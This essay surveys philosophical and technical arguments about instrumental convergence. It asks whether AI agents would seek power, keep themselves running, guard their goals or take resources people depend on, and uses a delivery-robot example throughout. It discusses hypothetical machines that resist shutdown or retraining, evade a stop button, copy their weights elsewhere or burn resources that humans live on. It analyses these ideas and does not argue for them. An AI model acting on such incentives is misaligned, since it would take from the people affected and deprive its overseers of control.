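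The three-in-four figure is a share of possible preferences, not the probability that a real machine would resist being switched off, because developers don't choose a machine's goals at random. An engineer could build a machine that ranks being off first whenever a person asks for it, and that machine would belong to the other quarter. Tarsney thinks the idea that power is useful for most goals contains an important truth, but that theorems with such specific assumptions give it only limited support. Some philosophers dispute the idea itself.

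### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to test whether a machine that keeps its own battery charged would leave everybody else's electricity alone. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or machinery, and some produce them. At the end the agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores. It is *indifferent* to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

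The model's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may tie up some resources for a while but pays them back and yields more. Building solar panels is their example, since the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. The paper proves three results about a region to which the agent is indifferent, or nearly so:

- If a cheap lunch there uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one equally good plan takes resources from the region.
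- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It tries to end with as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. In a case with two regions of four bits each, the agent values only the first, which starts as four 0s. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of its valued bits to flip the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns the whole second region, it can flip all four valued bits and finish with four 1s.

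Now suppose that the second region starts as four 1s and the agent values each of them at 0.4 points, compared with 1 point for each 1 in the first region. If it leaves them alone, it gets 2 points from the first region and 1.6 from the second, for a total of 3.6. If it burns them, it scores 4, so it burns them even though it values them. It would leave them alone if it valued each one at more than half a point.

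If people live in the second region, an agent's indifference to them does not protect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer the suggestion that powerful machines would ignore humanity because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. An agent can use resources both in space and on Earth, so it would leave Earth's alone only if taking them would use up more than it gained. They doubt that it would, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. That averages about 115 watts over day and night, slightly more than a human body uses.

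This answer applies only to a machine that can collect the sunlight. Today's machines depend on people to make and connect their equipment, so they can't easily gather resources on their own. In the model, an agent would also trade with people for as long as trade brought in more than force would. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best possible plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can't be used to predict when a system with limited abilities would start to behave this way.

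The model is less helpful on self-maintenance, because its agent is outside the universe it acts on and has no body that could break. The paper suggests a crude fix, in which the agent permanently loses the ability to affect anything if certain regions of that universe enter certain states. A delivery robot's charging station could be such a region. The robot might not value the station for its own sake, but it would have reason to keep the station working as long as it had deliveries to make and no other way to get them made.

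## Does it follow that such a machine would act to protect itself?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, which leaves a gap in the argument that machines would look after themselves. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet very few set out to become billionaires. Gallow uses himself as an example. Great wealth might help him pursue his ends, but he values it less than the time it would take to get, and he might well fail. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from usefulness to pursuit. Whether pursuing something is rational depends on what it would require, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing.

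One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would delay the milk. Similarly, maintenance would have helped the delivery robot on the three-day job by making a breakdown less likely, but that wasn't worth the lost deliveries, so the robot skipped it.

Some people answer that these drawbacks will shrink as machines become more capable, so a superintelligent machine would seek every advantage. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects the drawbacks to be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply if we know nothing about the machine's goal, but when we know the goal, we can often work out how large the drawback is, as we did by counting the robot's lost deliveries.

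### An agent with random desires

To test the argument without assuming a goal, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents Sia's desires by assigning each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia would like it, and he treats these numbers as random. Every possible world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and the numbers are independent of one another. Sia always takes the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow asks whether we could still predict Sia's choices better than chance, which would be one in three if Sia had three acts to choose from.

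If Sia has only two possible acts and no later choices, it does not follow that it would protect itself. It is as likely to prefer switching itself off for good as to prefer staying on, because a world without Sia is as likely to have a high number as a world with it. In more complex decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to be middling, while the utility of an act with a certain result is a single random number, which is more likely to be very high or very low and therefore more likely to be the highest of the options. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

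Sia is also more likely than not to prefer keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and will certainly pick *a* if it changes its desires now. If it keeps them, it can have whichever it prefers of "unchanged with *a*" and "unchanged with *b*". If it changes them, it gets "changed with *a*". When the values Sia assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the better of the first two beats the third two times in three.

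The same reasoning produces a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, because the largest of many random numbers is usually larger than a single one drawn alone. Gallow derives this bias both for an agent that settles on a complete plan and sticks to it, and for one that decides again at each step while predicting its own later decisions.

He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence as such. None of these reliably makes the future more predictable, and a new and disruptive agent might make it less predictable by surviving. Even where a bias exists, the act it favours may still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

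### Why open options are not the same as survival

This is consistent with the theorem by Turner and colleagues, although in that theorem staying on is the better choice for most ways of assigning rewards. If Sia had to choose between being off for good and staying on with three outcomes to pick from, it would stay on three times in four. Staying on brings extra options in this case, as it does in the theorem's standard examples, but Gallow doesn't assume that it always does. If staying on led to only one outcome, such as guarding an empty warehouse forever, the chance of Sia choosing it would fall to one in two.

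He also describes a case in which the choice that leaves more options open also risks destruction. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of destroying itself. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many plans start with a round of roulette and only one starts with the safe option, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play. By the same reasoning, a robot that could either stay in its dock for good or cross a dangerous road to reach a whole city would tend to cross the road.

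One critic objected online that Gallow's one-off decisions are irrelevant, since instrumental goals are about improving one's position for later. Gallow replied that he started with easy cases and then extended the results to sequences of choices. That answers the objection, but he also assumes that the scores Sia gives to different worlds are independent, which makes Sia very unlike a machine with a job. Sia would give unrelated scores to two worlds that differ only in the colour of one parcel. A delivery robot, by contrast, gives a low score to nearly every world in which it breaks down on the first morning and nobody replaces it, and this pattern gives it a reason to maintain itself. Gallow accepts the randomness for the sake of argument and calls it a fair concern that a trained machine would be more likely to want to do the task it was trained for.

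David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different problem for predicting behaviour by counting options. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem now implies that most agents would enter. If they really would, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. Thorstad has some sympathy with the alternative, that a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. But in that case we can't learn much about what an agent will do by counting the states in a model, and it no longer matters much that "off" is a single state.

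### Which option gives a machine more power?

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the original argument with weaker assumptions than Turner and colleagues used. He also treats the agent's preferences as random, but he doesn't require the values it assigns to different outcomes to be independent. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including results that are only probable. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could do everything there that it could do in the other position, and something else. Tarsney proves that, under these assumptions, an agent is more likely than not to choose the position that gives it more power.

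Survival usually passes this test. A working machine can stand still and do nothing, just like a destroyed one, but it also has other options. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. A broken-down delivery robot and an idle one may have different effects, because the owner replaces the broken one but leaves the idle one blocking the charger. If the robot's goal is for the parcels to arrive, breaking down could then be better than standing still, although working would normally be better than either.

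Gallow had warned that results of this kind can be trivial. Power is useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results also have implications for what agents would give up to get power. If money or energy improved an agent's prospects whatever its goals, almost any agent would accept a small enough risk to get more.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goal is unknown. In a small version of his example, an agent facing four possible outcomes chooses between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, while the boost gives one outcome a chance of one half and each of the others one sixth.

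An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes only the fourth. It is certain to be satisfied with the veto, and is satisfied five times in six with the boost. An agent that is hard to please wants only one outcome, which it gets one time in three with the veto and one time in two with the boost. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

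A machine that maintains itself might have money for only one improvement. It could buy a smoke detector, which guards against a disaster, or a faster processor, which raises its chance of doing something exceptional. Even if we expect the machine to seek power, we can't predict which it would buy without knowing whether it is trying to avoid the worst outcome or reach the best one.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power would need neither the veto nor the boost, so both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents would want it. He shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts more about a machine with a good chance of controlling almost everything than about one surrounded by rivals it can't overcome. In a world of many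 powerful parties, seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up things it wants, such as a quiet life.

### How much power, and at whose expense?

Omohundro's chess robot would rob banks to get money. The philosopher Thorstad also has plenty of uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it because, unlike the robot, he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

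Thorstad distinguishes the claim that many agents will pursue some power, as he does when he hopes for his monthly pay, from the much stronger claim that many will pursue so much that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future. Most people pursue some power, but few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. There is a similar difference between a robot that plugs itself in at night and one that cuts off a hospital's electricity to keep its battery full. Both act to stay charged, but only the second must be indifferent to patients or value its work more than their lives.

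One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. He adds that this changes when agents want different things and won't give way.

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that the argument fails at an earlier step, the claim that gathering enormous resources would *promote* almost any goal and so give almost any agent a reason to gather them. Whether that is true depends on what it means to promote a goal. It can't just mean making success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose a job applicant will be hired as long as they do nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

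Sharadin rejects two other baselines and favours always naming the alternative, so that we say an act promotes a goal compared with some other specific act. Whether gathering enormous resources would help with almost any goal then depends on the alternative. It would help compared with gathering none, but this is dangerous only if a machine can't gather a moderate amount instead, and people could make moderate amounts easy to get. Gathering enormous resources rather than a moderate amount would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that it would help with almost any goal. For example, if he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars makes success no more likely than one dollar does. He also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, and concludes that this account doesn't support the argument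 any better.

Sharadin's method gives different results for upkeep and for hoarding. A charged battery helps a robot with nearly any task, but a robot that only has to carry one parcel across the street gains nothing from having a private power station instead of a charged battery.

Sharadin's gum example works partly because the goal is small and immediate. Bostrom's machine with 32 paperclips to make had no deadline, so it could always use more resources to check its count. For a goal like that, enormous resources do make success slightly more likely than moderate resources would. The dispute is then about how strong a reason this gives the machine to acquire more, and Sharadin suspects that such reasons are usually extremely weak. They can be stronger when the goal has no limit, such as making as many deliveries as possible.

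### Could a machine rationally drop its goal?

Both Omohundro and Bostrom expect a machine to protect its goal as well as its hardware, and Gallow's second bias gives them some support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires a machine to protect its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to an end) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The original argument is supposed to apply whatever the machine's end is, so it relies only on means-rationality.

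Southan and colleagues argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take a means that one of its own goals requires. They call this the timing problem. Suppose that tonight a delivery robot deletes its goal of delivering parcels. No delivery has failed while it still has the goal, and by the time the parcels stay in the depot tomorrow, it no longer has the goal. On this argument, the robot isn't irrational in the relevant sense, but that doesn't mean machines will drop their goals.

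The natural reply is that the robot would be irrational to delete its goal tonight. It still wants the parcels to arrive, it can foresee that they won't if it deletes the goal, and keeping the goal is a means of getting them there. Deleting the goal is also irrational under expected utility theory if the robot's utility depends on how many parcels arrive. Such a robot ranks futures by its present preferences, even futures in which those preferences have changed, so a future without deliveries ranks low.

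A robot could instead judge each day's results only by whatever goal it had that day, in which case it would have no reason to keep tonight's goal for tomorrow. The disagreement is therefore largely about what it means to have a goal. The reply seems right for a machine that can plan a month of deliveries, because it has to judge tonight's actions by their effect on later parcels. The reply may not apply to an agent that pursues only what it wants at the moment, but that agent would also have little reason to order spare parts for next year.

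The timing argument doesn't directly affect a robot's reasons to preserve its hardware. A robot with a cracked wheel or a low battery still has its goal, so if it skips the repair or recharge, it neglects a means that its goal requires. Complete destruction is a harder case. A robot that drives off a bridge has no goal afterwards either, so the same reasoning would imply that it never fails at a goal it has. But driving off a bridge is plainly a bad way to deliver parcels, so this case is a reason to doubt the timing argument. If machines can rationally drop their goals, however, their reasons for upkeep are less secure, because a robot that no longer has the goal of delivering parcels no longer needs its wheels.

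### What if we know something about the goal?

Developers train a machine to do particular things instead of picking its desires at random from everything it could want, and many of those things take time. In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) uses this kind of goal to answer Gallow. If a goal requires a machine to keep running for a certain period, switching it off sooner leaves less of the goal achieved. That follows from the goal itself, regardless of how many other possible goals don't require the machine to keep running. Clark concedes that this argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict what a machine will do.

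Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider which goals training could produce. As Clark summarises them, they argue that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They argue this from mathematics rather than from experiments, and they assume that the agent does learn such a goal.

Thorstad also rejects the idea that goals are random, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. He could do many worse things to her, such as robbing or blackmailing her, but the number of bad options doesn't make him likely to choose one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He expects training to steer a superintelligent machine away from disaster in a similar way.

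He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, which he took as evidence that AI systems understand more than a literal instruction. The answer suggests that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools, because the model gave up nothing by rejecting an imaginary plan.

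Training can also teach an agent the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it then collected keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, a robot that had always charged before earning a reward might come to pursue charge for its own sake. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. That may be so, but the experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing what was only a means to reward in training, whether or not it still helps.

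A machine trained on long jobs would learn to keep its battery charged, but what it would learn about people is less clear. A company that trains a robot to deliver parcels for a month will reward it for recharging, because a robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything. The company can also reward it for stopping whenever a person tells it to. Long tasks therefore give developers a reason to build machines that keep themselves running through faults and power cuts, but not machines that resist their operators.

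Even a weak incentive for self-maintenance can be enough if acting on it takes little away from the machine's other work. The delivery robot gave up one delivery for a day's upkeep, so upkeep was worthwhile only if it expected to make more than 25 later deliveries. If a more capable robot gave up only a tenth of a delivery for the same upkeep, the threshold would fall to 2.5, and it would maintain itself every day except the last. We can predict this without guessing at alien desires because we know the robot's goal and can measure what it gives up in deliveries.

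Resisting people is different, because a machine may have goals besides doing its job. If the delivery robot gave even modest weight to obeying its operator, it might not disobey for the sake of a few extra deliveries. Tarsney points out that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about". That is a good reason for caution, since the harm could be enormous, but he doesn't claim that his theorems give that figure. He suggests that future work should calculate how often such an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off.

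The criticisms barely weaken the prediction that a capable machine with a long job would keep itself charged and repaired, provided it couldn't easily be replaced. That prediction rests on what the job requires and the resources upkeep uses, not on the assumption that the machine's desires are random. Whether the machine would also fight its operators to stay on depends on how much weight it gives their decisions, which we can't infer from the length of the job or the number of options the machine has. To predict that it would take the resources people live on, we would also have to assume that having more resources would keep helping it achieve its goal, that it gives people's welfare too little weight to hold back, and that it has a realistic chance of succeeding.

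## How do a machine's reasons for staying in operation differ from human drives?

A delivery robot that plans ahead charges its battery because it has parcels to deliver. People usually eat because they are hungry, and they get hungry even on days when they have nothing to do.

### Hunger and a low battery

A human drive begins with something the body has to keep within limits. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of core temperature, which in people settles between 36.5 and 37.5°C. An overheated person sweats without deciding to. Reflexes like this work in conditions the species evolved to handle and often fail in others. An animal in a burning building keeps breathing automatically, but the air holds too much carbon dioxide for that to help, and the animal feels that it is suffocating. Solms and colleagues think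 feelings exist for such situations, because the feeling gets better or worse as the animal tries different actions, so it can tell what is working before it is too late.

Their theory is controversial, but the sequence is familiar from hunger. The body runs short of energy, the person feels hungry, food becomes hard to ignore, and eating ends the feeling. Reasoning can't stop the feeling. A patient who has to fast before an operation knows that missing breakfast will do no harm, but still feels hungry. Hunger strikers refuse food for weeks, so people can have reasons strong enough to resist hunger, but they have to keep resisting because the urge to eat is still there.

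A person's needs compete for attention. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends, unless it becomes too urgent to ignore. They argue that the body can't add its needs into one total. An animal that tried only to reduce its total distress might run from the flames and then suffocate. A delivery robot can't make up for a missing wheel with extra charge either, but it can rank every repair on a single scale, the expected number of parcels delivered.

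A planning robot charges because it has calculated that its job requires electricity. A newborn baby feeds by instinct, without knowing that milk contains energy. It inherited that instinct from ancestors who survived because they fed as babies.

A drive responds to a signal, so it can miss the need it evolved to serve. The feeling of suffocation depends mostly on carbon dioxide, so a person breathing pure nitrogen would pass out with little warning. Drives can also lead animals to things they don't need. Some animals are drawn to cocaine and morphine, which have no nutritional value. By contrast, a robot that plans would have no reason to use a charger that lit up its battery indicator without charging the battery, unless it had learned to pursue the indicator itself. It could also respond to threats that its sensors don't measure, such as a manufacturer's plan, announced in a letter, to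 stop making its batteries in two years.

People also reason this way. They shop on Friday for Sunday's dinner, and a diver checks the tank long before running short of air. So people have an instrumental interest in food and air in addition to the drives of hunger and breathlessness. The argument from goals establishes only the instrumental interest for the robot.

A person gets hungrier as the hours pass, whatever they have planned, but the robot's interest in charging depends on how many parcels it would otherwise fail to deliver. With one parcel left and enough charge to deliver it, the robot has no reason to charge, even if its battery will be flat an hour later. With a thousand parcels left and no spare robot, it would give up 999 of them if that were the only way to deliver the last one, provided that its only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. An instrumental interest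 can therefore be much weaker or much more persistent than hunger, and it doesn't weaken with tiredness.

A meal ends hunger for a few hours, and a full battery ends a robot's reason to charge for a while. But a robot with an open-ended job could always use more power, as Omohundro's chess robot could. The human desire for money is a better guide to this behaviour than hunger is, because people have no bodily signal that they have enough money.

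A machine's reasons for staying in operation differ most from human drives when its goal changes. A courier who quits still gets hungry and has to eat. But if an operator cancels all of a delivery robot's jobs and gives it no others, the robot immediately loses its interest in electricity, although its battery needs as much charge as before. Omohundro and Bostrom would add that the robot has a reason to stop the operator from changing its goal. People don't protect their hunger in this way, and many gladly take a drug that reduces it.

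### Do survival drives come only from evolution?

If natural selection produced hunger and fear, a machine without that history may have nothing like them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Animals became intelligent because intelligence helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection built those aims into even the simplest nervous systems as instincts. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun expect robots to stay under human command even if armies of them fight a third world war.

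Zador and LeCun's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. These are good examples of intelligence without a wish to dominate, but not of intelligence without a wish to survive, because all elephants and orangutans eat, drink and avoid danger.

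The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same distinction between intelligence and motives in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will seize our cattle. He argues that people combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker also doubts that a hostile machine could get far without human help. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a faster chip in an instant but still needs someone to manufacture it.

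*The Selfish Machine* describes the view that people might have reason to fear intelligent beings from distant galaxies, which would have evolved, but not the intelligent machines they build themselves.

Bostrom's argument also starts from the claim that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goal, and it doesn't assume that a machine wants to live. In a 2019 online exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee with a flat battery. Evolution explains why people value their lives for their own sake, but the robot's reason doesn't depend on evolution.

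Pinker discusses machines that cause harm by pursuing a goal that people gave them, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He thinks such stories are self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand over control without testing it. They also require a machine that can outwit everybody but can't understand an instruction. He considers working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals to be part of intelligence.

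His point about testing is reasonable, since engineers develop products in stages and fix what goes wrong. But his point about understanding is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between thinking and wanting. If being smart is different from wanting something, a machine could know that its owners don't want the town flooded and still disregard their wishes. A machine smart enough to balance conflicting goals would protect the town only if the town's safety were one of those goals.

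The philosopher Maarten Boudry made a later version of the argument from evolution in an essay named after HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Human Progress's summary of the essay, people who fear that machines will resist shutdown compare them too closely to evolved organisms, because properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. The essay's title on Boudry's own site, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, is firmer about present systems.

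Whether a machine has a reason to resist being stopped depends largely on how its goal is designed. Suppose a robot's goal is to make as many deliveries as possible until somebody presses its stop button. A person controls the button, but the robot will make more deliveries if nobody presses it, so it has a reason to park where nobody can reach it. The designers would have to write the goal so that the robot gained nothing by keeping people away, perhaps by having it aim at whatever the operator currently wants. That may be possible, but it is an engineering problem they would have to solve even though natural selection never gave the robot a drive to survive.

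Zador and LeCun also assume that people choose a machine's goals. Developers try to, but they mostly train systems instead of writing their goals down. Training can instil a goal that nobody intended, as it did in the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Language models also learn from human writing, in which characters plead for their lives and plot to save themselves. A model could imitate them without having an evolutionary history. Neither possibility shows that a present system has a survival drive, but the claim that machines lack one unless people build it in is less reassuring if people can do so by accident.

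LeCun still holds his view, as Forlini (2026) reported in October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The French site Developpez's *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* describes his reasoning as much the same as in 2019: domination is a biological trait that people evolved, and AI systems will have precise objectives and built-in safeguards. His case now depends more on the safeguards than on the biology. Working safeguards would prevent a machine from acting against people to stay in operation, but if they fail, it may do so without any wish to dominate.

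Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about how often staying on is the better choice, reviewed the 2019 exchange under the name TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He often agreed with Russell but thought both sides were confused about what they disagreed on. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, given a particular environment and the goals a machine might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that the machine learns to seek it. That seems right. Zador, LeCun and Pinker argue well that we shouldn't expect machines to crave life or status, and Russell argues well that a machine could resist people without those cravings. But we can't tell from either argument how often developers will produce a machine whose goal outweighs its regard for the people in its way.

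### What would a machine be preserving?

Hunger and fear protect one living body, and people don't get to choose which. A machine's case is less settled. For a robot that a language model controls, there are at least four things it might try to keep. One is the robot itself. Another is the current *run* of the program, including whatever it holds in working memory. A third is the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produced. The last is the goal. When a person dies, the body, the train of thought and the aims ordinarily all end together. An operator can end some of a robot's four and keep the others:

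| Event | The robot | The run | The weights | The goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator pauses the program overnight | Kept | Kept, with a gap | Kept | Kept |
| The operator restarts the program from scratch | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| A lorry crushes the robot and the operator loads its backup into a new one | Lost | Lost back to the last backup | Kept | Kept |
| The operator retrains the model for a different job | Kept | Lost | Changed | Lost |
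| The operator installs a new model trained for the same job | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless somebody archives them | Kept, if the training works |

What a machine values preserving makes a large difference to what it and people could disagree about. A machine that valued its current run would object to the restart that comes with an ordinary software update. One that valued its weights would not mind restarting, but might try to copy them to a computer in another building. One that valued only its goal would let the operator replace it with a newer model that it expected to deliver the parcels. It would object to retraining, which could change that goal, even though retraining does not damage the robot.

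Some of these conflicts would be easy to settle. If a machine cared only about preserving its weights, its operators could promise to keep the file on an unplugged disk, which needs no electricity or cooling. That promise wouldn't help a machine whose goal was to deliver parcels, because it couldn't deliver them while in storage.

A purely instrumental interest covers only whichever of the four the goal requires, and this can change from day to day. Pausing the robot overnight doesn't hinder its goal if there are no night deliveries, but the same pause on the eve of a deadline might leave dozens of parcels in the depot. The length of a pause also matters only if it affects the goal. A program that resumes after a year continues from where it stopped, though its street map may be out of date, whereas a body whose chemistry stopped for a year would have decayed.

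Backups reduce how much a robot loses in a breakdown. If the operator saves the robot's records every hour, a crash destroys at most an hour of them, and a replacement robot doesn't have to learn the district again. This weakens the robot's reason to resist being taken out of service, but also its reason to drive carefully.

A mechanic can also replace the robot's wheel while it is switched off. Over some years the owner might replace every part, and the robot's goal would give it no reason to mind as long as it could keep making deliveries. People accept replacement parts too, such as artificial hips, but the surgeon has to keep the rest of the body alive during the operation.

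Machines can be copied in a way that has no close parallel in human life. Suppose an operator starts two delivery robots from the same file, and their goal is for the parcels to arrive, whichever robot brings them. By evening their records differ because they have worked in different areas. If there is only enough power to keep one of them running, neither has a reason to prefer itself, apart from any useful records it holds, whereas human twins in that position would each still want to live.

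This makes it hard to say what would count as "survival" for an AI system. A language model might write about being switched off as if it were death, because people write about death, even though its weights remain on a disk and a thousand other runs continue elsewhere. We could not tell from its words which of the four, if any, it would act to protect.

### Do only living bodies have something at stake?

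Some biologists and philosophers think that machines differ from animals in a way that better batteries or planning would not change. In their view, food is good for a rabbit because of what a rabbit is, while electricity is good for a robot only because it helps the robot do a job somebody gave it.

In September 2026, Peter Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, wrote about AI and survival for The Conversation. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, which retells his article, he was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent. Marshall replies that evolution doesn't instruct an individual rabbit to stay alive. Natural selection is a historical process in which traits that help with survival and reproduction become more common over generations. Even if AI systems went through something similar, we couldn't learn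 from that what it means for one of them to continue.

A rabbit saves itself when it runs from a fox, but Marshall is more interested in what it does the rest of the time. It breathes, digests, regulates its temperature, repairs tissue and fights infections, and this work builds the structures that do the work. For example, the lining of its gut absorbs food, and every few days the rabbit rebuilds that lining from the food it has absorbed. For Marshall, being alive is this activity, not a result of it. An AI system that disables a shutdown script doesn't rebuild itself in this way. It continues its task while infrastructure that people designed keeps it running. Switching it off also differs from death, which is irreversible.

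The science writer Amanda Gefter also criticizes Harari in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Harari told a television audience that the language model GPT-4, unable to solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, hired a person online to solve one and claimed to have impaired vision. Gefter calls this account wildly misleading. She thinks our stories about AI developing a will to survive and seizing resources reveal more about us than about language models. She may well be right about why people like these stories, but the danger they describe could still be real.

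Long before language models, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that living things have stakes of their own because of their metabolism. A stone stays the same stone by keeping its matter, but an organism must keep exchanging its matter with its surroundings or die, so its existence is never secure. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a living system's continuous production of its own parts *autopoiesis*. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on the theory of life and mind, emphasises that this production is precarious, because each process in the body runs down unless the others support it. A cell that takes in no nutrients soon loses the membrane through which it took them in, whereas an unplugged server can sit in a cupboard for years and work again when plugged in.

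Basl attributes interests to vacuum cleaners as well as maple trees. Followers of Jonas have a stricter idea of interests and would attribute them only to the tree, because it makes itself and the vacuum cleaner doesn't.

The AI researcher Erik Bekkers and the philosopher Anna Ciaunica take the idea furthest. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), they imagine an AI that says it is conscious and begs for its life, and a baby born at 36 weeks who can't speak. Resources will run out within a day, and only one of them can stay plugged in. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI. They think that a subject of experience must keep itself distinct from the rest of the world, as a whirlpool does in an ocean, and that only autopoiesis can do this. An AI has no boundary of its own. It is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and people decide where to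 draw the line around it.

Bekkers and Ciaunica say the test doesn't depend on whether a system is made of carbon or silicon, so a machine could pass in principle. To pass, it would have to make its own working components out of raw matter. The robots at Columbia that pick up new links would fail, because people make the links. They know of no synthetic system that passes.

The distinction between raw materials and finished parts is less clear than this suggests. The human body can't make vitamin C or several of the amino acids in its proteins, so it has to get them ready-made from other organisms. An amino acid is much simpler than an electric motor, but that looks like a difference of degree, and Bekkers and Ciaunica need a firm line between subjects and everything else.

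The step from metabolism to feeling is harder to accept. It relies on a theory they call Biological Idealism, in which experience is fundamental and a living body is how a subject appears from outside. They acknowledge that the default view today is that minds arise from matter, so many readers will reject the theory. They also argue, without relying on the theory, that a perfect simulation of a mind need not be a mind, just as a perfect simulation of a kidney filters no blood. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the kidney comparison doesn't settle the dispute over whether feeling is more like filtering blood or more like adding.

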